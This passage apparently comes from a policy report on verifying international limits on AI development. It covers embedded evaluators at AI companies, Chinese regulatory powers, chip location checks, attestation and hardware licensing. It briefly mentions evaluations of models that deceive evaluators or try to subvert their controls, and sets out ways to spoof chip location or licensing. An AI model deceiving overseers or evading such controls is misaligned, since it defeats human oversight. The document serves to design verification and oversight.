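| | Intelligence to find unknown targets | Also valuable, but AI research is harder to spot than past weapons programs |
| | Interviews with researchers and officials | Easy to start; the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows them |
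| | International search warrants | Can uncover notes and files; national bodies might be too lenient or go too far |
| | Orders from leaders to comply | May deter violations but cannot detect them |
| | Lie detectors | Unproven, but a weak signal could prompt an investigation |
| | Sting operations | Could catch people willing to join a project or rent chips to it |
| Declared organizations | AI-assisted code review | Among the best; coverage and the AI's reliability are hard to guarantee |
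| | Resident auditors | Nuclear power plants offer a precedent |
| | Monitoring software on work devices | Common already, though not with outside inspectors |
| | Checks on users of chip design software | Relevant only if the agreement restricts chip research |
| | Checks on newly made chips | Relevant only if the agreement restricts chip research |
| | Signed statements by several employees | Cheap, but ineffective against a very competent violator |
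| | Advance registration of research plans | Mainly prevents accidental violations |
| | Review before publication | Would change a field that often shares its code |
| | Education for researchers | Cheap; helps whistleblowing and signed statements work |
| | Records supplied on request | Easier to accept than resident auditors, but weaker evidence |
| | Model tests for unexplained gains | Can justify an investigation but prove nothing |
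| | Secured workplaces | Useful if monitoring software is not enough |
| Declared chips | Review of training for new methods | Especially valuable, but cannot cover secret sites |
| | Monitoring of what models are asked and answer | Among the best, but users can disguise requests |
| | Review of training data | Needs more research; improvements are hard to define |
| | Classification of chip activity | Difficult unless the rule is very simple |
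| | Chips that run only approved models | Similar controls on digital media have a poor record |
| Spread of knowledge and models | Preventing AIs that can do AI research | Nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities |
| | Keeping such AIs from spreading | Company security would probably not stop a well-resourced state |
| | Protecting algorithms and data | Delays secret projects; the secrets are small and hard to guard |

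Checking training runs for new methods is a clever way to address small experiments. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on eight chips, but it would want thousands to train a powerful model with it. If inspectors review the code for every large run at monitored sites, the group cannot use its discovery there without risking exposure. To avoid that risk, it would also need a large secret data center, and Scher regards such data centers as the hardest problem of all.

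AI could make that problem worse, because a secret project that automates its research will need chips but few human experts. One advantage, according to Scher, is that people will object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than to similar monitoring of researchers. The paper reaches no firm conclusion about how easy research restrictions would be to verify. It also warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for surveillance or political repression.

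### Evaluators inside American companies

Some American AI companies have recently let outsiders examine their work, though not to verify a treaty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up.

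In the first step of Amodei's plan, every leading AI company would host a team of outside evaluators with about the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The later steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments.

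Anthropic committed itself to hosting evaluators whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too.

By mid-October, six METR employees had offices, computers and internal access at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, for example, and needs permission to publish.

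It is less clear whether METR can see the architecture of Anthropic's models, meaning how their parts fit together. NDTV lists it as off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says only that METR may have to leave certain architecture details out of its reports, a much smaller restriction. METR may be able to judge safety practices without seeing the architecture, but inspectors could hardly enforce a ban on new algorithms that way, because the architecture is one of the things a developer might have improved.

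OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

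UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues.

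Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have normal access.

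Independence is another concern because the companies choose their evaluators and, for now, could end the arrangement if they disliked the findings. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which was already its business partner. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's work, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei has since proposed that legislation require embedded evaluators.

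### What Chinese regulators can examine

Chinese regulators already have some of the legal powers that American evaluators lack. China's rules for generative AI let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Companies may also have to complete security assessments and register their services before launch.

These powers apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Regulators can review how such a company trained its model after the fact, but the rules do not place an independent evaluator in the laboratory during training. The rules would probably not cover a model that a company used only internally. Zhao adds that releasing a model's weights for anyone to download may not clearly count as a public service.

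China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes closer to Amodei's concerns. It warns of models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is guidance, so it gives nobody a legal right to enter a laboratory. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls to slow down as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think this response reflects geopolitical rivalry and may change if Chinese companies see similar dangers in their own models.

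### Why domestic oversight is not enough

From a favorable METR report, China would learn that an American nonprofit was satisfied, on terms it had negotiated with an American company. The United States would have even less reason to trust an assurance from Chinese regulators, because they are part of the government whose compliance would be in question. Neither system was designed to check compliance with treaty limits, and neither would necessarily cover a secret military project.

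Domestic oversight can still produce useful evidence. If a domestic evaluator such as METR publishes the size of a training run, foreign analysts can compare the figure with the company's chips and power supply. A false report would also require more people to lie than if the company reported alone. An agreement could also let foreign inspectors repeat a random sample of the domestic inspectors' checks.

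Domestic reports would be useful for this purpose only if they addressed precise claims. A claim such as "we have trained no model above 10²⁴ FLOP since March" is either true or false, while "we develop AI responsibly" is hard to disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also looks for ways to turn broad goals into claims that the two countries could check.

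### Could foreign inspectors avoid learning secrets?

Foreign inspectors could probably test a model without acquiring its weights. The developer would keep the model on its own computers and let the inspectors send it questions. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each would be about 40 megabytes of text, while the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, 25,000 times as much. The answers could help a rival train an imitation, so the agreement would need to limit the number of answers.

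Methods are much harder to protect, because an inspector who understands a new algorithm can remember it. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include a cooling-off period, but a company could not enforce one against a foreign official who has returned home. If OpenAI restricts what an American nonprofit may see, it is very unlikely to show more to inspectors from China.

Joint inspection teams would give each government the most confidence, since its own experts would see the evidence. Brazil and Argentina, for example, have inspected nuclear material at each other's facilities since the 1990s. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium without learning how to build a better centrifuge, but a joint team reading AI code would see the methods that the companies want to hide.

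Neutral inspectors from other countries would make leaks to the main rival less likely, but they would be hard to find, because the people best able to recognize a new training method mostly work for the companies under inspection or their competitors. An inspector might also pass secrets to a third country, and the United States and China would each have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing what they were based on.

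Restricted tests would reveal the least. Scher's automated code reviewer, for example, might report only that a program contains a new training algorithm. But the reviewer would need a list of the algorithms that existed when the agreement began, including unpublished ones. Companies could register hashes of their existing code at the start and produce the matching code if the reviewer later flagged it. Both governments would also have to trust the reviewer. Shih and colleagues discuss research on verification tools that both countries could trust, but Leicht and Singer say the science is still at an early stage.

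Using these options in sequence may be most practical. An automated reviewer would check all the code, and neutral inspectors would visit the developer to investigate its alarms. A joint team would see the code only if the inspectors could not resolve an alarm. This would keep most secrets inside the company, although a government that wanted to learn a rival's methods would have a reason to keep disputing the inspectors' findings.

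## Verifying where chips are

An inspector who has counted the chips in a data center knows where they were that day. To check that they stay there, the inspecting party can send people back or measure the chips' location over the internet. Measuring is much cheaper and doesn't require anyone to enter the building. But it depends on a secret key inside each chip and usually shows the region a chip is in but not the building.

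### From delay to distance

Advanced AI chips contain a cryptographic key that is supposed to never leave the chip. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and anyone can check that the signature came from that key. To measure how far away a chip is, a server at a known location sends it a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare a reply in advance.

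The signal has to travel there and back, so:

*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cable routes are indirect, network equipment adds delays and signing the reply takes time.

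Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a server in Singapore sends the chip a request and gets a reply signed with the chip's key within 10 milliseconds. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a round trip through fiber would take more than 20 milliseconds. If the key is still inside the chip, the chip is not in mainland China.

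Delaying a chip's reply can make it look farther away but not nearer, because a slower reply only increases the chip's maximum possible distance. A chip in Kuala Lumpur and one in Shanghai could both reply after 60 milliseconds, so a slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. The owner should therefore have to produce a fast reply, and inspectors should treat a slow one as a failed test that needs an explanation.

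Using several servers narrows the area. Suppose the server in Singapore shows that a chip is within 1,000 km of it, and another in Bangkok, about 1,430 km away, shows that the chip is within 800 km. The chip must be where the circles with those radii overlap, an area about 370 km wide and 1,100 km long. A third server to the east or west could shorten the overlap.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses overlapping circles in this way to reject false claims about a chip's location. In its test, one of 169 measuring points reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was too fast for the distance to its registered location. That location was wrong, and the software discarded the measurement because it didn't fit the others. A deliberate error would be more dangerous, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who took control of a server could falsify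 its measurements directly.

### Accuracy, servers and cost

Estimates of the method's accuracy vary widely. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. *The Chip Security Act*, from FAI, a think tank that supports the bill of that name, gives a median of about 100 km (60 miles) with a dozen or more servers. Georgetown University's CSET estimates about 30 km (20 miles) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

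Software can estimate a chip's likely distance, rather than just its maximum distance, from the usual delays on the internet, but this more precise estimate is easier to fool. Suppose a round trip to a city 500 km away normally takes 10 milliseconds. Someone with a direct private cable could get the same delay from 1,000 km away, so the software would place the chip at half its true distance. IAPS warns about this use of "dark fiber", cables that don't carry ordinary internet traffic.

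A chip connected by private fiber cannot be farther away than the calculated maximum, because the formula already assumes a perfectly direct cable. A microwave link could allow a greater distance, since radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious inspecting party would therefore use that speed, which raises the limit for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,000 to 1,500 km. Mainland China would still be too far from Singapore for a chip there to reply in time.

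The servers would be cheap compared with the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS estimates that a simple software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the IAPS report but give a higher estimate of up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The lower figure may cover only the easier task of showing that chips are not in a banned country. Even $12.5 million would buy only 300 to 400 H100s.

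It is less clear how soon the method could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald say that preparing it for export controls would take about a year, and that developers have already built a basic version for the H100. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted in AI Frontiers thinks Nvidia would need to do little more than update its firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that preparing it for an international agreement would take two to four years. It also casts doubt on whether the H100 is secure enough against owners who could remove the location check by reinstalling old firmware. New chips might therefore be necessary.

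An accuracy of 30 km is enough to enforce most export controls but not an agreement that requires chips to stay in declared buildings. If a state moved 1,000 chips to a warehouse across town, the chips' replies could still pass the location check. IAPS suggests watching for changes in a chip's usual delay, but a 30 km move might add only 0.3 milliseconds, and a change in the network could add the same amount.

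Inspectors could do better by putting a server inside the declared site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding secure processors to AI chips, notes that a nearby server can make the measurement very precise. A reply within 10 microseconds would mean that the chip was at most 1 km away. The chip's signing time matters at this scale, because each millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance. The chip would therefore have to do the slow part of the cryptography before or after the timed exchange. Inspectors would also have to seal the server in place or film it, because otherwise the state could move it along with the chips.

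### Satellites, tags and return requests

Satellite positioning is far more precise than measuring signal delay. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it to whoever is checking. But IAPS says that false GPS signals cost as little as $200 to produce, and real ones may not reach a chip indoors. Phone networks and Wi-Fi have similar problems.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
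|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 m | Easy to fake; poor reception indoors |
| Phone masts and Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 m in cities | Insecure signals; the chip needs an antenna |
| Signal delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Someone could copy the key; the chip must be connected |
| Physical tag | Depends on the tag | Someone can remove it from the chip |
| Return request | Shows only that the chip was within shipping distance | Does not show which building it came from |

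A tracking tag in a crate could follow chips from the factory to the data center. Measuring signal delay cannot locate chips in transit, because they have to be switched on and connected to reply. However, a tag shows only its own location, so a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind in a legal warehouse.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in particular chips for inspection at short notice. US officials would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Owners would have to use an established carrier, which would make it harder to ship a chip secretly from another country. Officials would check for replicas and swapped serial numbers, then send the genuine chips back.

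Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective for export controls. It would probably be less effective under a treaty. A state could take a chip from a covert site and mail it from a declared site in the same city, and inspectors would learn only that the state still had the chip.

### What a signed reply proves

A valid reply proves only that the chip's key is within the calculated distance. A government also wants to know whether the chip is with the key, who is using the chip, and for what.

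If someone extracts a chip's key, a small device holding that key could answer location checks from the permitted location while the chip works elsewhere. Each missing chip would require a separate stolen key. Stealing many keys would be difficult if each extraction meant taking a chip apart, but much easier if a design flaw let someone automate it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

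A relay is less of a threat. If a computer near the server forwards the challenge to a distant chip, the chip's reply still has to travel the whole distance, so it cannot arrive sooner than it would over a direct connection. Relays and fast cables are useful mainly against software that estimates distance from typical internet delays.

IAPS thinks that combining signal delay with a central chip register would make large-scale deception impractical for most opponents other than states. This exception matters for a treaty because states have the most money and expertise for attacking the chips.

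Even a chip's correct location does not show who is using it or what it is computing. The White House official who accused Moonshot AI said the company had remotely used chips in Thailand, and those chips could have passed every location check for Thailand. Verifying what a chip is computing would require chips that also report their activity.

### Chips that do not reply

A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage or switched off for maintenance. A state could pass off diverted chips as any of these innocent cases, just as it could list them as broken in an inventory.

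An agreement would therefore need a deadline for each chip to reply and a procedure for when a chip misses it, such as sending an inspector to confirm that the chip is there. The deadline also limits how long chips can be away. If they had to reply only once a month, a state could move them, finish a short training run and bring them back before the next check. Daily checks at random times would make this much harder.

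Some data centers, particularly military ones, may have no internet connection. Inspectors could bring a server to the building and carry out the exchange over the internal network. The result would be only as recent as their last visit, unless the host allowed them to leave the server there.

Like inventory checks, location checks cannot find chips that nobody registered, and they do not work on legacy chips without a suitable key.

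### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had cleared the Act for inclusion in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

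The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Commerce would not have to choose signal delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds that signal delay was one of about four options in the committee's March version, which also included periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that these inspections need not be random, so owners could prepare for them.

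The Commerce Department already requires operators in its program for approved foreign data centers to keep logs of their chips and report every six months, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The department's November rule on renting chips addresses a different problem, because it applies even when the chips are where the supplier says they are.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

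Nvidia has since promoted its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A program on the customer's servers sends data about the chips to an online service that Nvidia runs. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia's location technology locates chips using the communication delay between them and Nvidia's own servers.

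On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. They could then prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 4% of the roughly 2.7 million H100-generation chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2024 alone.

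Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts or which chips it covers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence works on the H100's generation of chips but provides cryptographic attestation, a signed statement of a chip's identity and configuration, only for the two newer generations. For H100s, auditors may therefore have to rely on data that the owner's server could falsify.

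### What China objects to

China objected to American chip tracking even before it became a requirement. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to get in.

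China's concern is partly about secrecy. A list of chip locations would help the United States find military data centers or choose targets in a war. The software that measures location could also collect other data, and a later update might let a foreign company slow the chips down or switch them off.

The Chip Security Act would not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which would disable a chip or restrict where it works, according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The clause does not appear to forbid Nvidia from adding one, although CAIS Action Fund says it does. Either way, China would have to trust that American software does only what Nvidia claims.

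### A tool that both sides could trust

Under export controls, one government sets the rules and its own companies can run the system. The United States wants to know whether American chips have reached China, and it doesn't need China's approval to ask Nvidia's customers. Under a treaty, each side would check the other. The system would have to cover Chinese chips as well as Nvidia's, and neither government could rely on servers the other controlled.

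Each government could run its own servers, perhaps in its embassies. The United States would not need to trust the Chinese network between its embassy in Beijing and a data center, because China could delay the signals but not make them travel faster than their maximum speed. But the measurement would be rough. Huawei's Horinger site is about 400 km from Beijing, so even a reply with no added delay would show only that the chips were somewhere within 400 km of the embassy. Confirming that the chips were in a particular building would require a server on site, which both governments would have to inspect.

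The two sides would also have to agree on which keys are genuine. Nvidia normally vouches for the keys in its chips. If it secretly gave the US government spare keys, a device in a declared data center could use them to answer location checks for chips that did not exist, while real ones ran elsewhere. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Inspectors from both countries could therefore record each chip's key when they register the chip at the factory.

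A treaty system could also collect much less information than Fleet Intelligence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that measures its own distance from a server without identifying itself, then issues a signed statement that it is in a permitted area. The inspecting party would not learn where in that area the chip was. This might make location checks acceptable at sensitive sites, but both governments would have to trust the processor that makes the statement and agree on who could change its firmware.

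## Chips that report or limit their own use

Location checks do not show what a chip is computing. If chips counted their own operations and signed the result, inspectors could learn this without probes on power cables or copies of network traffic. A chip could also stop when it reached a limit, which would prevent a violation rather than just help inspectors detect it. Prevention needs much stronger protection against tampering, because the limit has to hold even when the chip's owner no longer cares about getting caught.

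### The parts involved

Recent AI chips already have some of the necessary parts. One is the secret key, burned into the chip by the manufacturer, that signs replies to location checks. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) concludes from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has both protections.

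The H100 also has counters for its floating-point operations, memory use and communication with other chips. But as Ansari points out, these counters are for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through firmware. Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering by the owner.

AI chips lack a tamper-resistant enclosure, a sealed housing that reveals any attempt to open it or erases the key in response. IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices with such enclosures. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the housing without leaving an opening for tools.

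### From measurement to accepted report

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself that someone else checks. Nvidia offers this mainly to cloud customers who do not want to rely on the cloud company's word. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, describes a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a component, such as the firmware or a setting. These records can show which firmware a chip is running but not how much it has computed. For an AI agreement, Nvidia would have to add a count of operations.

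The table follows such a report, using Nvidia's existing steps as set out there and in *EnclaveX* (2026), with the count added:

| Step | What happens | What inspectors have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Inspectors send the chip a random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report | That nobody can predict the number |
| Measurement | The chip hashes its firmware and settings and reads its counter | The counter, and the firmware that reads it |
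| Signature | The chip signs the measurements and the random number with its key | That nobody has copied the key |
| Identity | Inspectors follow a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the manufacturer | That the manufacturer has certified only genuine chips |
| Comparison | Inspectors compare the hashes with the manufacturer's reference values | That the approved firmware is honest |
| Acceptance | Inspectors compare the count with the owner's declaration | That the register of chips is complete |

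Chinese inspectors checking an American data center would depend on Nvidia for most of these steps, and American inspectors in China would depend on Huawei. A valid signature shows that the approved firmware produced the report, but not that the firmware counts correctly.

### Activity reports

A count for each chip would still not show inspectors whether the chip had trained a model or served one. A more informative report would list the programs and data that the chip had used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes records of this kind that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing. A server's processor and AI chip first sign a record of the software they start with. A temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full log can check it against the signatures.

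The log reveals how the developer trains its models, so it has the same confidentiality problem as a training transcript. A program inside the protected environment could examine the log and sign only its conclusion, but someone would first have to write one that reliably recognizes forbidden work.

These records depend on confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data and isolates the work from the machine's operator. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's version covered only a single server. In April 2026, Ansari still described the lack of support for several chips working together as its central limitation. That description is now out of date, because *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between chips and combines the attestation of the processor and the AI chips. A large training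 run would need the same protection across thousands of servers.

Security tests have found weaknesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a test in which researchers intercepted the traffic between an Nvidia chip and its host computer. The contents of the commands were encrypted, but most of the accompanying information was readable. An attacker who controlled the host could alter some of that information, and so might repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers did not forge an attestation report, and they could not examine some of Nvidia's most important software because Nvidia does not publish the code.

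### Licenses that run out

Offline licensing is a simpler approach in which a chip stops after a set amount of use unless its owner provides a new license. The chip therefore doesn't need to recognize what it is computing. The approach is called "offline" because the owner can deliver the license by any route, so the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection.

Petrie's sample license allows one chip 10¹⁵ clock cycles. The chip goes through these steps:

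1. It checks that the license carries its own identification number and the regulator's signature, and that the license is newer than any it has used before.
2. It records the license as used, in memory that the owner cannot rewrite.
3. It subtracts clock cycles from the allowance as it works.
4. At zero, it stops and looks for another license.

The sample license lasts just under a week on an H100 running at a typical speed of about 1.7 billion cycles a second. In that time, a chip computing at the rate assumed earlier performs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so about 4,200 chips with one license each could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. A license limits how long chips can run, so by itself it cannot enforce a limit on training. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licenses only after auditors have seen evidence that the owner followed the rules. This could keep the chips from being useful for a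 second violation, though it would not prevent the first.

Most of the attacks Petrie considers are attempts to get more use out of a license. The identification number prevents an owner from copying one license to thousands of chips, and the record of used licenses prevents an owner from using the same license repeatedly. The chip has to keep that record in tiny fuses that can change only once, and it may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each weekly license used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years. The regulator could issue longer licenses, or the chip could request a new one with a random number each time it starts. An owner could also stockpile licenses, so Petrie would have chips attest that they have used the old ones before the regulator issues more.

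Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version would take about six months to develop and could reach existing chips within a year through a firmware update. But he did not have access to Nvidia's design details, and he acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it.

Petrie (2025) later proposed a stronger version for new chips in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Thousands of small security circuits would be scattered across each chip, and each would check licenses independently and control some essential function, such as directing data to the right place. An attacker would have to bypass most of the circuits without damaging the chip. The circuits would contain only the regulator's public key, so there would be no secret to steal. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers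 add defenses against voltage attacks and leaking signals.

### A second processor that checks the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would both report and control how a chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, much simpler "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor. It could check what the chip had done and sign a short claim, such as "this model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train", without revealing the exact figure or the model.

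When thousands of chips work together, adding up their operations can count the same work more than once. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back. If each chip kept a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne solve this by having every guarantee processor keep a separate entry for each chip and send the whole list with the data. The receiver compares that list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip, so it never counts the same work twice. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

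A developer might also save a partly trained model, then load it as "data" into a new run whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect outside data in advance, or that the system hold it for several months before use. With a three-month delay, splitting a run into ten parts would add more than two years. The delay would also inconvenience honest developers who need fresh data, so the system could admit small amounts of data immediately as long as the processor kept a tally.

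The guarantee processor also has to check that the AI chip performs the calculations its owner declares, which it could do by repeating a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne think the processor should ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat roughly 0.5% of the work.

Some rules can't be enforced by any such processor. For example, a chip searching software for security flaws does the same calculations whether its owner plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. The chips were originally meant to enforce every rule automatically, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The flexHEG researchers now consider this infeasible for early versions and expect that inspectors will still have to visit.

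Nobody has published a working flexHEG system. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power, one of the inputs the processor would use. They estimate that an outside group could develop a version for existing chips in two to four years for $10 million to $100 million, if it proves easy to integrate.

### Detecting or preventing

A chip that only reports needs an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, so that inspectors find out if a state breaks it open. If the chip enforces a rule, the enclosure would have to disable it before an attacker could remove the controls, because a state might break the enclosure openly and keep using the chip. Petrie and Aarne's options for disabling it include a surge of voltage from charged capacitors, fuses throughout the chip, and a small amount of material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits. The fuses would have to be part of the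 chip's design, while the capacitors could perhaps be added to existing hardware.

Nvidia has already tried to make its chips limit one kind of work. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up scarce graphics cards, it announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia said checks between the card's chip, firmware and driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

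The limit failed within weeks, when Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The company then put a revised limiter on several other cards. By August 2021, mining software could reach about 70% of full speed on them. In May 2022, about a year after the revised limiter came out, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the cards.

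The accidental driver release shows how one faulty version can undo a restriction. Petrie warns that licensing firmware could fail in the same way, because if the manufacturer signs a flawed version, chips that have not yet moved to a later one can keep running it indefinitely. He expects licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. FlexHEG rules about training would have to make that distinction.

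Miners could also change their software and see at once whether the card still slowed down. Petrie and Aarne expect owners to test a chip that blocks forbidden training in the same way, until some disguised version gets through. A chip that only reported to inspectors would give its owner less feedback. Inspectors could also store the reports and check them again later with better methods, which might reveal disguised training they had missed the first time.

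The limiter's failure is weaker evidence about chips built for a treaty, because Nvidia was trying to protect the supply of graphics cards, not to enforce an agreement between governments, and the limiter had no tamper-resistant enclosure. On the other hand, the people who defeated it had far fewer resources than a state.

### What is ready now

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones that can be deployed now, such as power monitoring and physical inspection, do not depend on new functions in the chips. The chip-based ones come later:

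| Ansari's category | Chip-based mechanisms | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Attestation built on existing commercial features; location checks by software | Engineering, but no fundamental research |
| Requires research and development | Counting FLOP on the chip; attesting to workloads; flexHEG claims; licenses enforced by hardware; off-switches | Working prototypes |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures; limits on communication built into chips | A clear way to build them |

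Petrie's firmware licensing doesn't fit neatly into these categories, since he thought existing chips could support it within a year. He and Ansari differ partly because they have different opponents in mind. A firmware license might stop a company that had bought smuggled chips, while Ansari asks what would hold up in a treaty.

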